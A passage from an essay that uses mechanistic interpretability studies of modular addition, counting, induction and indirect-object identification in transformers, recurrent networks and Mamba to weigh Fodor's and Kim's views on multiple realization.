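In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared two kinds of one-layer transformer trained to compute a + b modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, which can weight positions differently depending on the input. The other had fixed, equal attention weights, so its attention layer could only add the embeddings of a and b (the lists of numbers that represent them).

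They concluded that the networks with ordinary attention used the algorithm above, which they named the clock. Those with fixed attention used another, which they named the pizza. Both start by placing a and b on a circle. The clock adds the angles of the two points, while the pizza adds the points as vectors, coordinate by coordinate:

E_a + E_b = 2 cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

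The difference is easy to see modulo 12 at frequency 1, where consecutive numbers are 30 degrees apart, as on a clock face, except that the angles run anticlockwise, starting from the right.

| Sum | Angles of the inputs | Clock: total angle | Pizza: vector sum | Direction of vector sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + 4 = 7 | 90°, 120° | 210° | (−0.50, 1.87) | 105° |
| 9 + 10 = 7 | 270°, 300° | 570°, which is 210° | (0.50, −1.87) | 285° |
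| 1 + 7 = 8 | 30°, 210° | 240° | (0, 0) | none |
| 2 + 8 = 10 | 60°, 240° | 300° | (0, 0) | none |

The clock gives both pairs that add up to 7 the same angle, which is the angle of 7. The vector sums for those pairs point in exactly opposite directions, so a network that uses them must treat opposite points as equivalent. It can do this with absolute values, which ReLU units compute easily because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

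In a simple version of the method, we halve the vector sum to get a midpoint (x, y), then compute |x| − |y| and (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2. For 3 + 4, the midpoint is (−0.25, 0.93) and the results are −0.68 and −0.35. For 9 + 10, both coordinates change sign and the results stay the same. The point (−0.68, −0.35) is at 207 degrees, and the nearest number on the dial is 7, at 210 degrees. The angle is slightly off because |cos t| − |sin t| only approximates cos 2t. Trained networks use a more complicated approximation of the same kind.

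The two algorithms produce different logits:

- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The pizza algorithm's extra factor is 0.97 for 3 + 4 but 0 for 1 + 7, because 1 and 7 are on opposite sides of the circle and cancel out. The same happens with 2 and 8, so this frequency cannot distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8. The network has to use other frequencies to get the answer, and modulo 12 these must be even, since 1 and 7 are opposite at every odd frequency.

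Zhong and colleagues found that trained networks contain a remedy of this sort, which they called an accompanying pizza. At frequency 2, 1 and 7 are both at 60 degrees, so their vector sum is too. The opposite direction is 240 degrees, the position of 8 on the original dial. The numbers 4 and 10 also cancel at frequency 1. Their vector sum at frequency 2 is at 240 degrees, and the opposite direction, 60 degrees, gives the correct answer, 2. No two numbers are exactly opposite modulo 59, but nearly opposite pairs have a weaker form of the same problem.

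Several measurements supported the distinction. When the researchers reduced the fixed-attention network's embeddings to a single circle, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its logits and the clock formula 75%. With three circles, this network was right 91% of the time, compared with 100% for the network with ordinary attention. The researchers also measured how similarly a logit responds to small changes in the two embeddings. This similarity was 99% in the fixed-attention network, as expected if only the sum of the embeddings matters, and 33% in the network with ordinary attention.

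Zhong and colleagues then trained networks with intermediate amounts of attention. As attention increased, the networks changed from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm at a fairly sharp threshold, which was higher in wider networks.

This looked like very good evidence for Fodor's view. Ordinary training on the same data had produced two mechanisms that differed in how they reached the answer, as Polger and Shapiro's test requires. Jaegwon Kim would have pointed out that this difference also limits prediction. Someone who had studied only pizza networks would wrongly expect clock networks to have trouble with opposite pairs too.

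### One template for both

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that clocks and pizzas are versions of one algorithm, which they related to the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, we can identify any whole number from 0 to 11 by its remainders after division by 3 and by 4. To add 3 and 4 modulo 12, we can add their remainders modulo 3, which gives 1, and modulo 4, which gives 3. The only number in this range with these remainders is 7.

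Frequencies can also be combined to identify the answer. Modulo 12, frequency 4 places consecutive numbers 120 degrees apart on a circle, so the numbers fall on only three points, one for each remainder after division by 3. At frequency 3 they fall on four points, one for each remainder after division by 4. Numbers that share a point form a coset, and the answer is the only number in the right coset at both frequencies.

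A prime modulus such as 59 has no factors other than 1 and itself, so no frequency groups the numbers in this way. McCracken and colleagues therefore defined approximate cosets, which are runs of neighbouring points on the circle. At frequency 17 modulo 59, for instance, 0 has neighbours 7 and 52, followed by 14 and 45. A neuron that responds most strongly to 0 responds almost as strongly to 7 and 52. Each frequency gives higher scores to a set of answers, and the correct answer is the one that belongs to every set.

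They also proved that few frequencies are needed. Suppose the network's logits are sums of m cosine waves with randomly chosen frequencies. With probability at least ρ, the correct answer beats every wrong one by more than δm if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

With ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, five frequencies are enough for a modulus of 59, and nine for a modulus of 5,900. The number of frequencies in trained clocks, pizzas and MLPs did grow roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the modulus. The researchers could also replace the first-layer neurons with simple waves without reducing accuracy in most of the settings they tried.

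A wave is always positive over some run of neighbouring points, so any neuron that computes a wave and passes it through ReLU meets the definition of responding only to approximate cosets. The claim that neurons respond this way is therefore less informative than the finding that neurons in such different networks compute waves at all.

A shared template doesn't remove multiple realization either. McCracken and colleagues compare their template to a standard graph search method, which a programmer can write with a linked list or a queue. They describe the earlier mechanisms as different realizations of the template. Fodor could agree with this description, on which modular addition networks run one algorithm and have at least two kinds of realizer.

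### A shared geometry

A second paper from the same group challenged the claim that there are two kinds. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, started from a formula for a neuron's value before ReLU:

N(a, b) = cos(wa + φ_L) + cos(wb + φ_R)

The phases φ_L and φ_R determine which values of a and b make the neuron respond most strongly. Suppose they are equal, and call both of them φ. The formula then becomes

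N(a, b) = (cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ

The quantities in brackets are the two coordinates of the vector sum in the pizza algorithm. A hundred neurons, each with a different value of φ, therefore still depend on only two numbers, and at frequency 1 modulo 12 each would respond the same way to 1 + 7 and 2 + 8.

Their theorem concerns a group of neurons with the same frequency and assumes that the two phases follow the same statistical distribution. If the phases match in every neuron, the group's values depend only on the vector sum, and the possible vector sums fill a disc. If the phases are independent, the values depend on four numbers (cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb). These trace out a torus, the surface of a doughnut, because a and b each contribute a separate angle. Under these assumptions, the neurons' values before ReLU cannot have the clock's geometry, which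 is a single circle of summed angles.

To find out which case occurs in practice, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained 703 one-layer networks of each of four designs, all with a modulus of 59. Two designs were the transformers with fixed and ordinary attention. The other two were plain MLPs, one taking the sum of the two embeddings as input and the other taking their concatenation. They also downloaded the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published.

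They used principal component analysis to find the directions in which activations vary most. In the published clock and pizza networks and the MLP that received a sum, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variation within a group of neurons, as the theorem predicts for a disc. In the MLP with concatenated inputs, four directions accounted for about 25% each, as the theorem predicts for a torus.

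The larger sample gave similar results. In both kinds of transformer, most neurons responded most strongly when a and b were equal or close, which indicates matching phases. On a standard measure of distance between distributions, the two kinds of transformer were 0.02 to 0.03 apart, while each was at least 0.17 from the MLP with concatenated inputs.

So the clock networks also began with vector addition. This is consistent with most of what Nanda and colleagues measured, because much of their evidence came from the logits and from neurons after ReLU. Waves in a + b appear there whether the network multiplied the coordinates directly or added them first and then applied ReLU, so the two accounts differ mainly about an intermediate step.

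### Differences that remain

The two kinds of transformer have nearly the same geometry in the first layer, but they differ in other ways. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a distance of 0.78 between them on Zhong and colleagues' similarity measure, which is based on small changes to the embeddings. The largest distance between any two designs was 1.35, so 0.78 is substantial. They also found that a few neurons in the networks with ordinary attention contained the clock's waves in a + b before ReLU, so attention was doing some multiplication.

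They went further and wrote that the clock does not occur naturally in practice. Evidence from another architecture counts against this. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, to add modulo 23. The letters A to W stood for the numbers. The model took pictures of two letters as input and produced a picture of the letter for their sum.

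When each letter always had the same picture, the model used four main frequencies. After the attention layer and before the next non-linear function, products such as cos wa sin wb had mostly replaced the separate waves in a and in b. The products appeared in the combinations that the trigonometric identities require, as expected for the clock's second step. The researchers did not apply the phase test, so the comparison is indirect, but it suggests that the absence of clocks may be limited to the designs that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained.

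The MLP with concatenated inputs is a clearer exception. Its neurons responded about equally to all inputs, whereas in the other three designs their responses weakened as a and b moved apart. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues stress that the disc is a projection of the torus, in which adding the two points on the torus gives the point on the disc. But this projection discards information, since 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 are different points on the torus and the same point on the disc.

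Fodor and Kim disagree about this kind of case. The weakening is not part of the definition of modular addition, so it is a fair test of prediction. Someone who observed it in pizzas would correctly predict it in networks with ordinary attention, but wrongly predict it in networks with concatenated inputs. The prediction succeeds or fails depending on whether the networks share a geometry, much as Kim said of jadeite and nephrite.

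### Multiplication and permutations

Networks can also look more varied than they are because researchers describe them in unsuitable terms. Earlier studies of modular multiplication found that networks used nearly every frequency, so their algorithm seemed different from the one for addition, and messier. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this apparent difference to the mathematical tool those studies chose. It finds that the network multiplies by adding exponents. This works because, modulo a prime, every number except 0 is a power of a single base. Modulo 7, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so 2 × 4 is 3⁶, which is 1. If we arrange the numbers by exponent instead of by size, the network uses only a few frequencies and its neurons fall into clear groups.

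A similar dispute concerns networks trained on permutations, or reorderings. The 120 permutations of five objects form a group, called S5, because we can combine any two and undo any one. Given permutations a and b, the network must find the single permutation c that has the same effect as doing b and then a.

Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks combine group elements using representations. A representation assigns a matrix to each element of a group, so that multiplying the matrices of two elements gives the matrix of their combination. In modular addition the matrices are rotations, so the trigonometric solution is a special case of this method.

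For S5, we can represent each permutation as a 5 × 5 matrix with a 1 in row i and column j if the permutation sends object j to place i, and 0 everywhere else. To score a possible answer c, we multiply the matrices of a, b and the inverse of c, and add up the diagonal entries of the product. This sum counts the objects that end up where they started, so it is 5 if c is correct and 3 if c is wrong by a single swap. Trained networks would use more compact matrices, but the principle is the same.

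Chughtai and colleagues applied this account to S5, to addition modulo 113 and 118, and to the rotations and reflections of a 59-sided polygon. The networks differed in the representations they relied on, which changed with the random seed.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) gave a different account of networks trained on permutations, based on cosets. One kind of coset is the set of all permutations that send a given object to a given place. Of the 24 permutations of four objects, six leave object 4 where it is, six send it to place 1, and so on. If b sends object 4 to place 1, and a sends whatever is in place 1 to place 2, then b followed by a sends object 4 to place 2. Enough facts like this identify the combined permutation, much as remainders identify a number. McCracken and colleagues take this finding to refute the earlier account and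 to support their own view that networks rely on cosets or approximate cosets.

Evidence for both descriptions was easy to find because each 1 in the 5 × 5 table means that the permutation belongs to a particular coset, the 24 permutations in S5 that send object j to place i. Weights that fit a representation will therefore often fit a set of cosets as well. The descriptions differ on whether the network multiplies matrices or checks coset membership, and closeness of fit alone can't show which it does.

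In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) tried to combine the two accounts and test the result more strictly. The circuit they describe uses a finite set of vectors that a representation's matrices rearrange among themselves. The matrices come from the first account, and the permutations that send one vector to another form the cosets in the second.

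They tested explanations by turning each one into a compact proof that the network's accuracy is above some level. Running all 14,400 pairs of inputs establishes the accuracy of an S5 network. A good explanation should make it possible to guarantee nearly the same accuracy with less computation, while one that gets the mechanism wrong should give a poor guarantee. This test is more demanding than measuring how much variation a formula explains.

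Much of the variety in this dispute was therefore in the descriptions rather than the networks. But the networks did differ in which representations they used, since this choice varied with the seed. In addition modulo a prime, the choice hardly matters. Renumbering the inputs and outputs by multiplying them all by a suitable number turns a network that uses frequency 17 into one that uses frequency 1, so the two differ in little more than labelling, like networks with reordered units. The representations of S5, however, come in several sizes, and no renumbering turns a 4 × 4 matrix into a 6 × 6 one. Two S5 networks trained from different seeds can therefore share a general method and still carry different information about each permutation.

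### Addition in a language model

The networks described so far did only arithmetic. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) examined how Llama-3.1-8B, a general language model with eight billion weights, answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model represents the months on a circle of twelve but doesn't use the circle to add. It computes 6 + 8 = 14 as an ordinary sum, then converts 14 to February in later layers.

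The addition depends on 28 neurons in the MLP of layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons there. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in that MLP reduced it only to 86%. The model uses the same neurons for calculations with months, weekdays and hours. They form groups whose activations repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers, which suits decimal arithmetic but not a twelve-month year.

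Interchange interventions supported this account. Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find the part of the model's state that carries the sum. When they copied this part from a question about months into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to output the full sum, such as 14. The model also gave different numbers for sums of 3 and 15, although both correspond to March. When the copied state came from questions the model had answered wrongly, it still produced the correct sum in 63% of interventions, so in those cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

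A small network trained on addition modulo 12 could not fail in this way, because it has no separate conversion step. Most of Llama's errors on questions spanning a year or less came when the answer had to pass from December to January. Both networks add with circles, but that description is too coarse to predict where they go wrong.

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, point out that "the addition circuit" consists of several parallel computations, each ambiguous without the others. Neurons whose activity repeats every five numbers cannot distinguish 14 from 4, 9 or 19, so other groups of neurons have to rule those out. They add that what researchers call "the" feature for a concept can be several internal representations with similar roles. Whether Llama contains one realizer of addition or several partial ones working together therefore depends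 on how finely we describe it. Feucht and colleagues studied only this model, and they caution that others may add differently.

### How far this supports Kim

Two mechanisms thought to be different share an intermediate property, the vector sum, which nobody had looked for in the clock networks. Kim's procedure works well here. The role is to add modulo n, groups of neurons with matching phases fill it, and the formula for N(a, b) explains how. One derivation covers all such networks, whatever the seed and whether or not the attention is trainable, so researchers then only have to measure the frequencies and phases.

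A defender of Fodor could object, as with the hand-built network, that the vector sum is only an abstraction. But principal component analysis found the sum's two dimensions without using any information about addition. The objection is stronger against the previous step, in which the researchers grouped neurons by frequency, because they had to know which number each input stood for.

The number of frequencies grew logarithmically in clocks, in pizzas and in MLPs that received the two embeddings side by side, so this pattern seems to hold across different geometries, covering both discs and tori. It isn't part of the definition of modular addition, and Fodor expected this sort of generalization across different realizers. Kim could answer that it holds because all these networks add up waves to form their logits, which is the only thing the proof assumes about them. Both points are correct,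 and together they fit Block's view that realizers can belong to one kind for some predictions and to different kinds for others.

These conclusions also cover fewer networks than the word "universal" suggests. Zhong and colleagues found clearly circular embeddings in only 34% of the one-layer transformers they trained, and in 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The rest had embeddings that formed lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later study. Some of these networks may still use circles, since a network that mixes several frequencies in each principal component would fail the test for circularity. Others may add in ways that nobody has yet described. Because circular embeddings were rarer in deeper networks, studies of small networks may overstate how uniformly networks solve the task.

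## Counting and copying in different architectures

Changing the architecture is the largest change researchers can make to a realizer while still running it on an ordinary computer. The addition networks received both numbers at once, so none of them had to store earlier inputs. In sequence tasks, a network has to carry information from earlier items to later ones, and each architecture does this differently.

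### Three kinds of memory

A recurrent network has to fit all its input so far into its state, a single list of numbers, and makes each prediction from that list alone.

A transformer's attention heads can read the vectors for all earlier positions, so the model doesn't have to select in advance which information to store. However, its memory use grows with the length of the text.

A state-space model such as Mamba is built in layers like a transformer, but each layer has a state of fixed size. Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, give the update rule, which for a single number is

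h_new = e^(ΔA) × h_old + ΔB × x

Here x is the input and Δ is a gate that the layer computes from x. Suppose A is −1, B is 1, the old state is 5 and the input is 2. If Δ is 0.01, the new state is 4.97, so the input has barely changed the state. If Δ is 3, the new state is 6.25, and only 0.25 of that comes from the old state. Mamba also has a short convolution, which mixes each item with the previous three before the state is updated.

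*A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz, 2026) proves that, for simplified versions of the two architectures, neither is always better. State-space models need less memory than attention when position determines which earlier item matters, but exponentially more width when the network has to find an item by its content.

### Counting up and down

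In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) adapted a task previously used with people whose language lacks exact number words. The network reads 1 to 20 items, then a trigger symbol, and must produce the same number of responses followed by an end symbol. For two items, the sequence is D D T R R E. The training data contain no quantity labels, and the researchers held out sequences with 4, 9, 14 and 17 items to test generalization.

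They trained two recurrent designs, GRUs and LSTMs, and transformers with two layers, usually with five seeds for each condition. They kept only networks that were right more than 99% of the time, then compared them with three programs:

- The up-down program keeps one count, which rises with each item and falls with each response. It stops at zero.
- The up-up program counts items and responses separately and stops when the two counts are equal.
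- The third program keeps no count. At every step it looks back over the whole sequence, adds 1 for each item, subtracts 1 for each response, and stops if the total is zero.

The test for a running count used distributed alignment search with rotations. Suppose one network run has read D D D, and another has read D T R and is about to stop. If we copy the count of 3 from the first run into the second, the second should produce three more responses before stopping. An intervention was scored as correct only if every later symbol was right.

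When items and responses were different symbols, copying the count succeeded in 95% of interventions in GRUs and 99% in LSTMs. Copying the variables of the up-up program succeeded in between 42% and 54%. In a plot of one GRU's states, the states moved along a line as items arrived, jumped sideways at the trigger, and moved back along a parallel line during the responses.

In the transformers, the running count scored 11% to 13%. The value that the third program gives each item scored 88% in transformers without position information and 80% in those with it. The transformers with position information could partly rely on it, since a trigger in seventh place usually means a fixed number of items. When Grant and colleagues inserted meaningless symbols to break the link between position and number, the score in these transformers rose to about 94%.

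Failing to find a running count does not prove that there is none, but two other results support that conclusion. The researchers replaced the whole output of a transformer's first layer at the current position with the output from another sequence. In 96% of cases, the transformer continued as it would have without the replacement. A recurrent network could not do this, because its state is its only record of the past.

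They also proved that a running count needs depth. To update the count at one position, a transformer has to read the previous count from the position before. A layer can read only what earlier layers have computed there, so each update needs another layer. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) describes the same limit as a state that moves up through the layers as the text proceeds. Two layers are therefore far too few to keep a running count up to 20, but one layer of attention can add up the whole sequence from scratch. If each item (D) counts as 1 and each response (R) as −1, the average is 1/3 over D D R and 0 over D D R R.

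The proof still allows some transformers to keep a running count. A deep transformer could update a count over several steps, and one that writes out its intermediate results can read its earlier totals.

### Whether the counters share an algorithm

The recurrent networks and the transformers behave the same way but use different algorithms, at least if an algorithm includes what it stores between steps. Counting therefore isn't one algorithm with two kinds of realizer. Kim's procedure would need two structure types, with different roles as well as different mechanisms, because nothing in the two-layer transformer fills the role of a running count.

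A coarser description, that the network subtracts the number of responses from the number of items and stops at zero, would cover both the recurrent network and the transformer. But that is little more than a statement of the task, so it falls on the unhelpful side of Shapiro's dilemma. It also provides no basis for predicting that overwriting the latest state would make a recurrent network lose count but barely affect a transformer.

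The two recurrent designs are a better candidate for multiple realization, since both kept a running count but update their states by different rules. The similarity weakened when Grant and colleagues used the same symbol for items and responses. They could still recover the count with rotations in LSTMs, at 96%, but the score in GRUs fell to 37%. Someone who had studied only LSTMs would have made the wrong prediction about GRUs, and Kim would have warned against that inference.

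Even this difference depends on which maps we allow. With general linear maps, which can stretch and skew as well as rotate, the count in those GRUs scored 99%, but the variables of the up-up program also scored 97% to 98%. This may be because the up-down count is one up-up count minus the other, so a linear map can compute it from the two counts. High scores with linear maps show that researchers can control the count in both designs, but they are weak evidence about which of the two programs a network uses.

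### Copying a continuation

Suppose a text reads "Nora Finch opened the letter. Nora", and the model has to predict the next word. A model that has never seen this name can still answer "Finch" by copying what followed "Nora" the first time. Researchers call this induction. Catherine Olsson and colleagues linked it in 2022 to pairs of attention heads that recur in many transformers. The pair works in three steps:

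1. At "Finch", a head in an early layer looks back one position and adds the information that the previous word was "Nora".
2. At the second "Nora", a head in a later layer searches for a position with that information, and finds "Finch".
3. The later head copies "Finch" forward, which raises its probability as the next word.

The later head is called an induction head. Mamba has no attention heads, so it has to do this differently or not at all.

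Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, studied a Mamba model with 130 million weights and 24 layers. They replaced selected internal states with states from a text that had a different word in place of "Finch", and measured how far the score for "Finch" fell. It fell most when they replaced the state in layer 17, less for layer 20, and hardly at all for the other layers. The information entered the layer 17 state one word late, at "opened", where the short convolution had combined "Nora" and "Finch". The second "Nora" then retrieved "Finch" from the state. Wang and colleagues could not explain the delay, but they concluded from a qualitative comparison of the circuits that Mamba and transformers implement the same induction algorithm. They did not measure how similar the circuits were.

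They also used sparse autoencoders to compare features in this Mamba and a Pythia transformer of similar size. For each Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it most closely. The average correlation was 0.74, compared with 0.76 for a second Pythia trained from another seed and 0.81 for a second autoencoder on the same Pythia. Changing the architecture therefore seemed to lower the correlation only slightly more than changing the seed did.

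That comparison probably makes Mamba look somewhat more similar to Pythia than it is. Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia, so each Pythia feature had about 590,000 possible matches in Mamba but only 295,000 in the second Pythia. A larger pool tends to contain a closer match. The best matches were also mostly simple features that respond to a single word, suffix or punctuation mark. Two models could share all of these features and still process them differently.

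### Where the association is stored

A more controlled test gave a different answer at first. In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on lists of 32 key-value pairs followed by a query. For example, after "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1" and the query "C", the answer is 3. They changed the relevant key (here the first C), which made the network answer incorrectly, and then restored the original internal state at one position between the first and second layers. If restoring it at the value (the 3) corrects the answer, the first layer has stored the key with the value, as in induction. If restoring it at the query corrects the answer, the first layer has already looked up the value.

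The table shows the average probability of the correct answer in the widest networks. The Based architecture alternates short convolutions with a form of attention that needs less computation, and DeltaNet is another recurrent design.

| Architecture | Original | Key changed | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100% | 4.8% | 100% | 4.3% |
| Based | 98.5% | 7.4% | 98.5% | 7.1% |
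| Mamba | 90.3% | 4.9% | 5.4% | 90.3% |
| DeltaNet | 84.8% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 84.7% |

This test looked only at what passes between layers, where it found evidence of induction in transformers and Based but not in Mamba or DeltaNet. When Arora and colleagues intervened inside Mamba's layers, they found that the short convolution was moving information about each key, usually to the next key, one place later than in a transformer. Wang and colleagues had seen the same delay. Arora and colleagues concluded that Mamba also performs induction, with both stages inside one layer.

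Mamba failed to learn this task without the convolution. On a second task, with tree-structured data in which a key and its value could be far apart, it scored 93.4% without the convolution. It did so by storing the key at the value's position in one layer and retrieving it in the next, as transformers do. Ordinary training therefore produced two mechanisms for induction in one architecture, depending on the task and the components available.

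Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, found a similar two-stage process in full-sized language models. One head gathers each segment of the text into its last position, and another fetches the needed segment. In a version of Llama-3.1-8B cut down to about four billion weights, disabling either of two heads reduced the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, from 66% to about 25%, the score for guessing, while scores on tests of knowledge stayed at 39%. Two Mamba-based models also relied on a few such heads. Developers had trained one of them to imitate Llama, so it is weaker evidence of convergence than Falcon-Mamba-7B, which has no such connection to Llama.

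Bick and colleagues attributed their disagreement with Arora and colleagues to the shallow networks and artificial tasks that Arora's group used. The discovery inside Mamba's layers resolves much of that disagreement.

### What carries over between the copiers

Copying is a stronger case of multiple realization than counting. Transformers and Mamba use the same algorithm if we describe it as storing each item with its predecessor and later looking up the current item. They carry it out with different parts. Mamba uses a convolution, and without it can fail to learn the task. If we also require storage and lookup to happen in separate layers, most of these Mamba networks run a different algorithm, so this is no longer a case of multiple realization.

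At the coarser level, some regularities hold across the architectures. For example, retrieval is concentrated in a few heads, which is not part of the definition of copying. Fodor could claim this as a generalization across realizers. However, other abilities of transformers also tend to concentrate in a few heads, so the pattern may have more to do with training in general than with copying.

Characteristic errors carry over less well from one architecture to another. Researchers usually attribute Mamba's poor retrieval to its limited memory. Yarden and colleagues tested this by naming the person before giving the phone book, so the model had to remember only one number. Mamba still did badly on long phone books. Putting the word "target" before the right entry in these phone books more than doubled the accuracy of an eight-billion-parameter Mamba.

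The label improves accuracy through its effect on the gates. Yarden and colleagues copied the gate values for the ten digits of the phone number from a run with the label into a run without it, and accuracy rose almost to the level with the label. Copying them the other way removed the benefit. Without the label, an entry's relevance became easy to read from the model's internal state only after nearly ten layers, and the gates took several more to reflect it. By then, many of the layers that should have stored the number had already processed it without doing so. A transformer keeps every entry and can search for the right one later, so nobody could have predicted this failure from induction heads alone.

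### How many structure types

Kim's reduction would need several structure types for copying, and an architecture's name does not reliably indicate which type a model has. Based and the transformer share a type because both store the key at the value's position. Mamba also has this type when it lacks a convolution and learns the tree-structured task, but not when it has a convolution.

In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) switched off the attention heads in three hybrid models, which combine attention with recurrent or state-space layers. Each model's ability to find a fact in a long text fell to zero, and repeating the text and the question did not help. The damage was fairly specific to retrieval, since one model, Jamba, lost only 6.6 points on a set of general language tests. Pure state-space models can retrieve, so the corresponding layers in these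 hybrids apparently never learned to, because attention was available.

Retrieval is not always confined to attention heads. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) found that 11 of the 20 attention heads and 5 of the 492 state-space heads were critical for retrieval in a hybrid converted from a one-billion-weight Llama. A local reduction would have to specify the whole network, because the same kind of layer can perform retrieval in one model and contribute almost nothing to it in another.

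## One grammatical task in GPT-2 and Pythia models

Local reduction would take much less work if one explanation covered a whole family of models. Researchers have examined this in two families of transformers, GPT-2 (released by OpenAI in 2019) and Pythia, using a small task called indirect-object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object of "gave". Both families are small and old by current standards, but the task remains a common test case, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses it on GPT-2 small.

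### The circuit in GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Across 100,000 sentences of this kind, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. A simple algorithm would be enough for this task. It would find all the names so far, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

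To find out how the model does it, they worked backwards from the output. They replaced what one head contributes to a later component with what it would have contributed if the sentence had contained three unrelated names. If this reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one, the route between the two components mattered. The search led to 26 heads, most of which carry out three steps:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads look back at the first "John" and record its position. Induction heads, which also help models copy continuations, flag the repetition too, but they do so by looking at the word after the first "John".
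2. At the final "to", inhibition heads pick up this record and steer the next group of heads away from "John".
3. That group, the name movers, therefore draws mostly on "Mary" and copies the name to the output.

The inhibition heads pass on both the repeated name and its position, and the position has the larger effect. So the network mostly excludes a position in the sentence, whereas the simple algorithm would delete a name.

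On this account, the network recognizes "John" as the subject because the name is repeated, so it should make more errors when both names are repeated. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John's gift, the model gave the wrong name the higher probability 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. With an extra sentence about John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the increase. They admit that someone could have found such sentences without knowing the circuit. But the definition of the task doesn't imply this error, so it is the sort of regularity that could distinguish Fodor's view from Kim's.

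### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues then knocked out all the name movers at once by replacing their outputs with averages. The right name's lead fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. Wang and colleagues called the eight most influential of these heads "backup name movers". Before the knockout, four of the eight already behaved much like name movers. Of the other four, two copied both names equally, one favoured the first "John", and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses.

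They suspected dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so would favor networks with backup components. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar self-repair in a seven-billion-weight model trained without dropout. The task was to recall facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. When they replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, a later attention layer sometimes increased its own contribution. Late MLPs, which normally lower the leading answer's score, also lowered it less. For middle layers, these two responses together made up for about 70% of the drop in the answer's score.

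Only some of this seems to qualify as Bickle's multiple realization within one system. The clearest case is in the intact network, where duplicate-token heads and induction heads both detect the repeated name, but in different ways. The backup heads are only possible realizers of name-moving until the knockout makes them actual ones. An MLP that lowers the answer's score less than usual isn't a second realizer, because it hasn't taken over the missing layer's function. At layer 23 of 32, where the compensation was most predictable, nearly all of it came from MLPs, so the 70% figure overstates how far one component can take over another's function.

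Kim could treat the damaged network as a new structure with its own local reduction, but that seems excessive for a network that still performs the same three steps. A better option is to extend the description of the original network to include the backups and the conditions that activate them, so that a single conditional mechanism covers both the intact and the damaged network. McGrath and colleagues give a toy version of such a mechanism in which the output is x + f. The term f is zero while x has its normal value, and supplies the missing value when someone sets x to zero.

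Kim's second step, finding whatever fills the role, was unfinished even for GPT-2 small, an intensively studied example. The 26 heads alone reproduced 87% of the right name's lead. Wang and colleagues also removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full network, which should affect both equally if the circuit leaves nothing out. For most sets of heads it did, but when they searched for bad cases, they found sets where the two differed by as much as 3.09 points, compared with an original lead of 3.56.

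### From one model to a family

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, looked for the same circuit in the larger GPT-2 medium and found all of its components, but one behaved differently. In GPT-2 small, negative name movers lower the score of the names they draw on, including the right one, which makes the answer slightly worse. In GPT-2 medium, the corresponding head draws only on the second "John" and lowers that name's score. This head contributed more to the right name's lead than any other head.

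They also tried a task with no obvious connection to the name task. The model reads a list of three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and has to give the color of one. GPT-2 medium was right only 49.6% of the time. Of the 32 most important heads, 25 were the same as in the name task, but the inhibition heads were not singling out the wrong colors. When the researchers adjusted three inhibition heads and the negative mover to act as they do in the name task, accuracy rose to 93.7%. The mover heads also attended less to the wrong colors, as expected from the analysis of GPT-2 small. A generalization from GPT-2 small therefore held in a larger GPT-2 model, on a task that neither analysis had been designed for.

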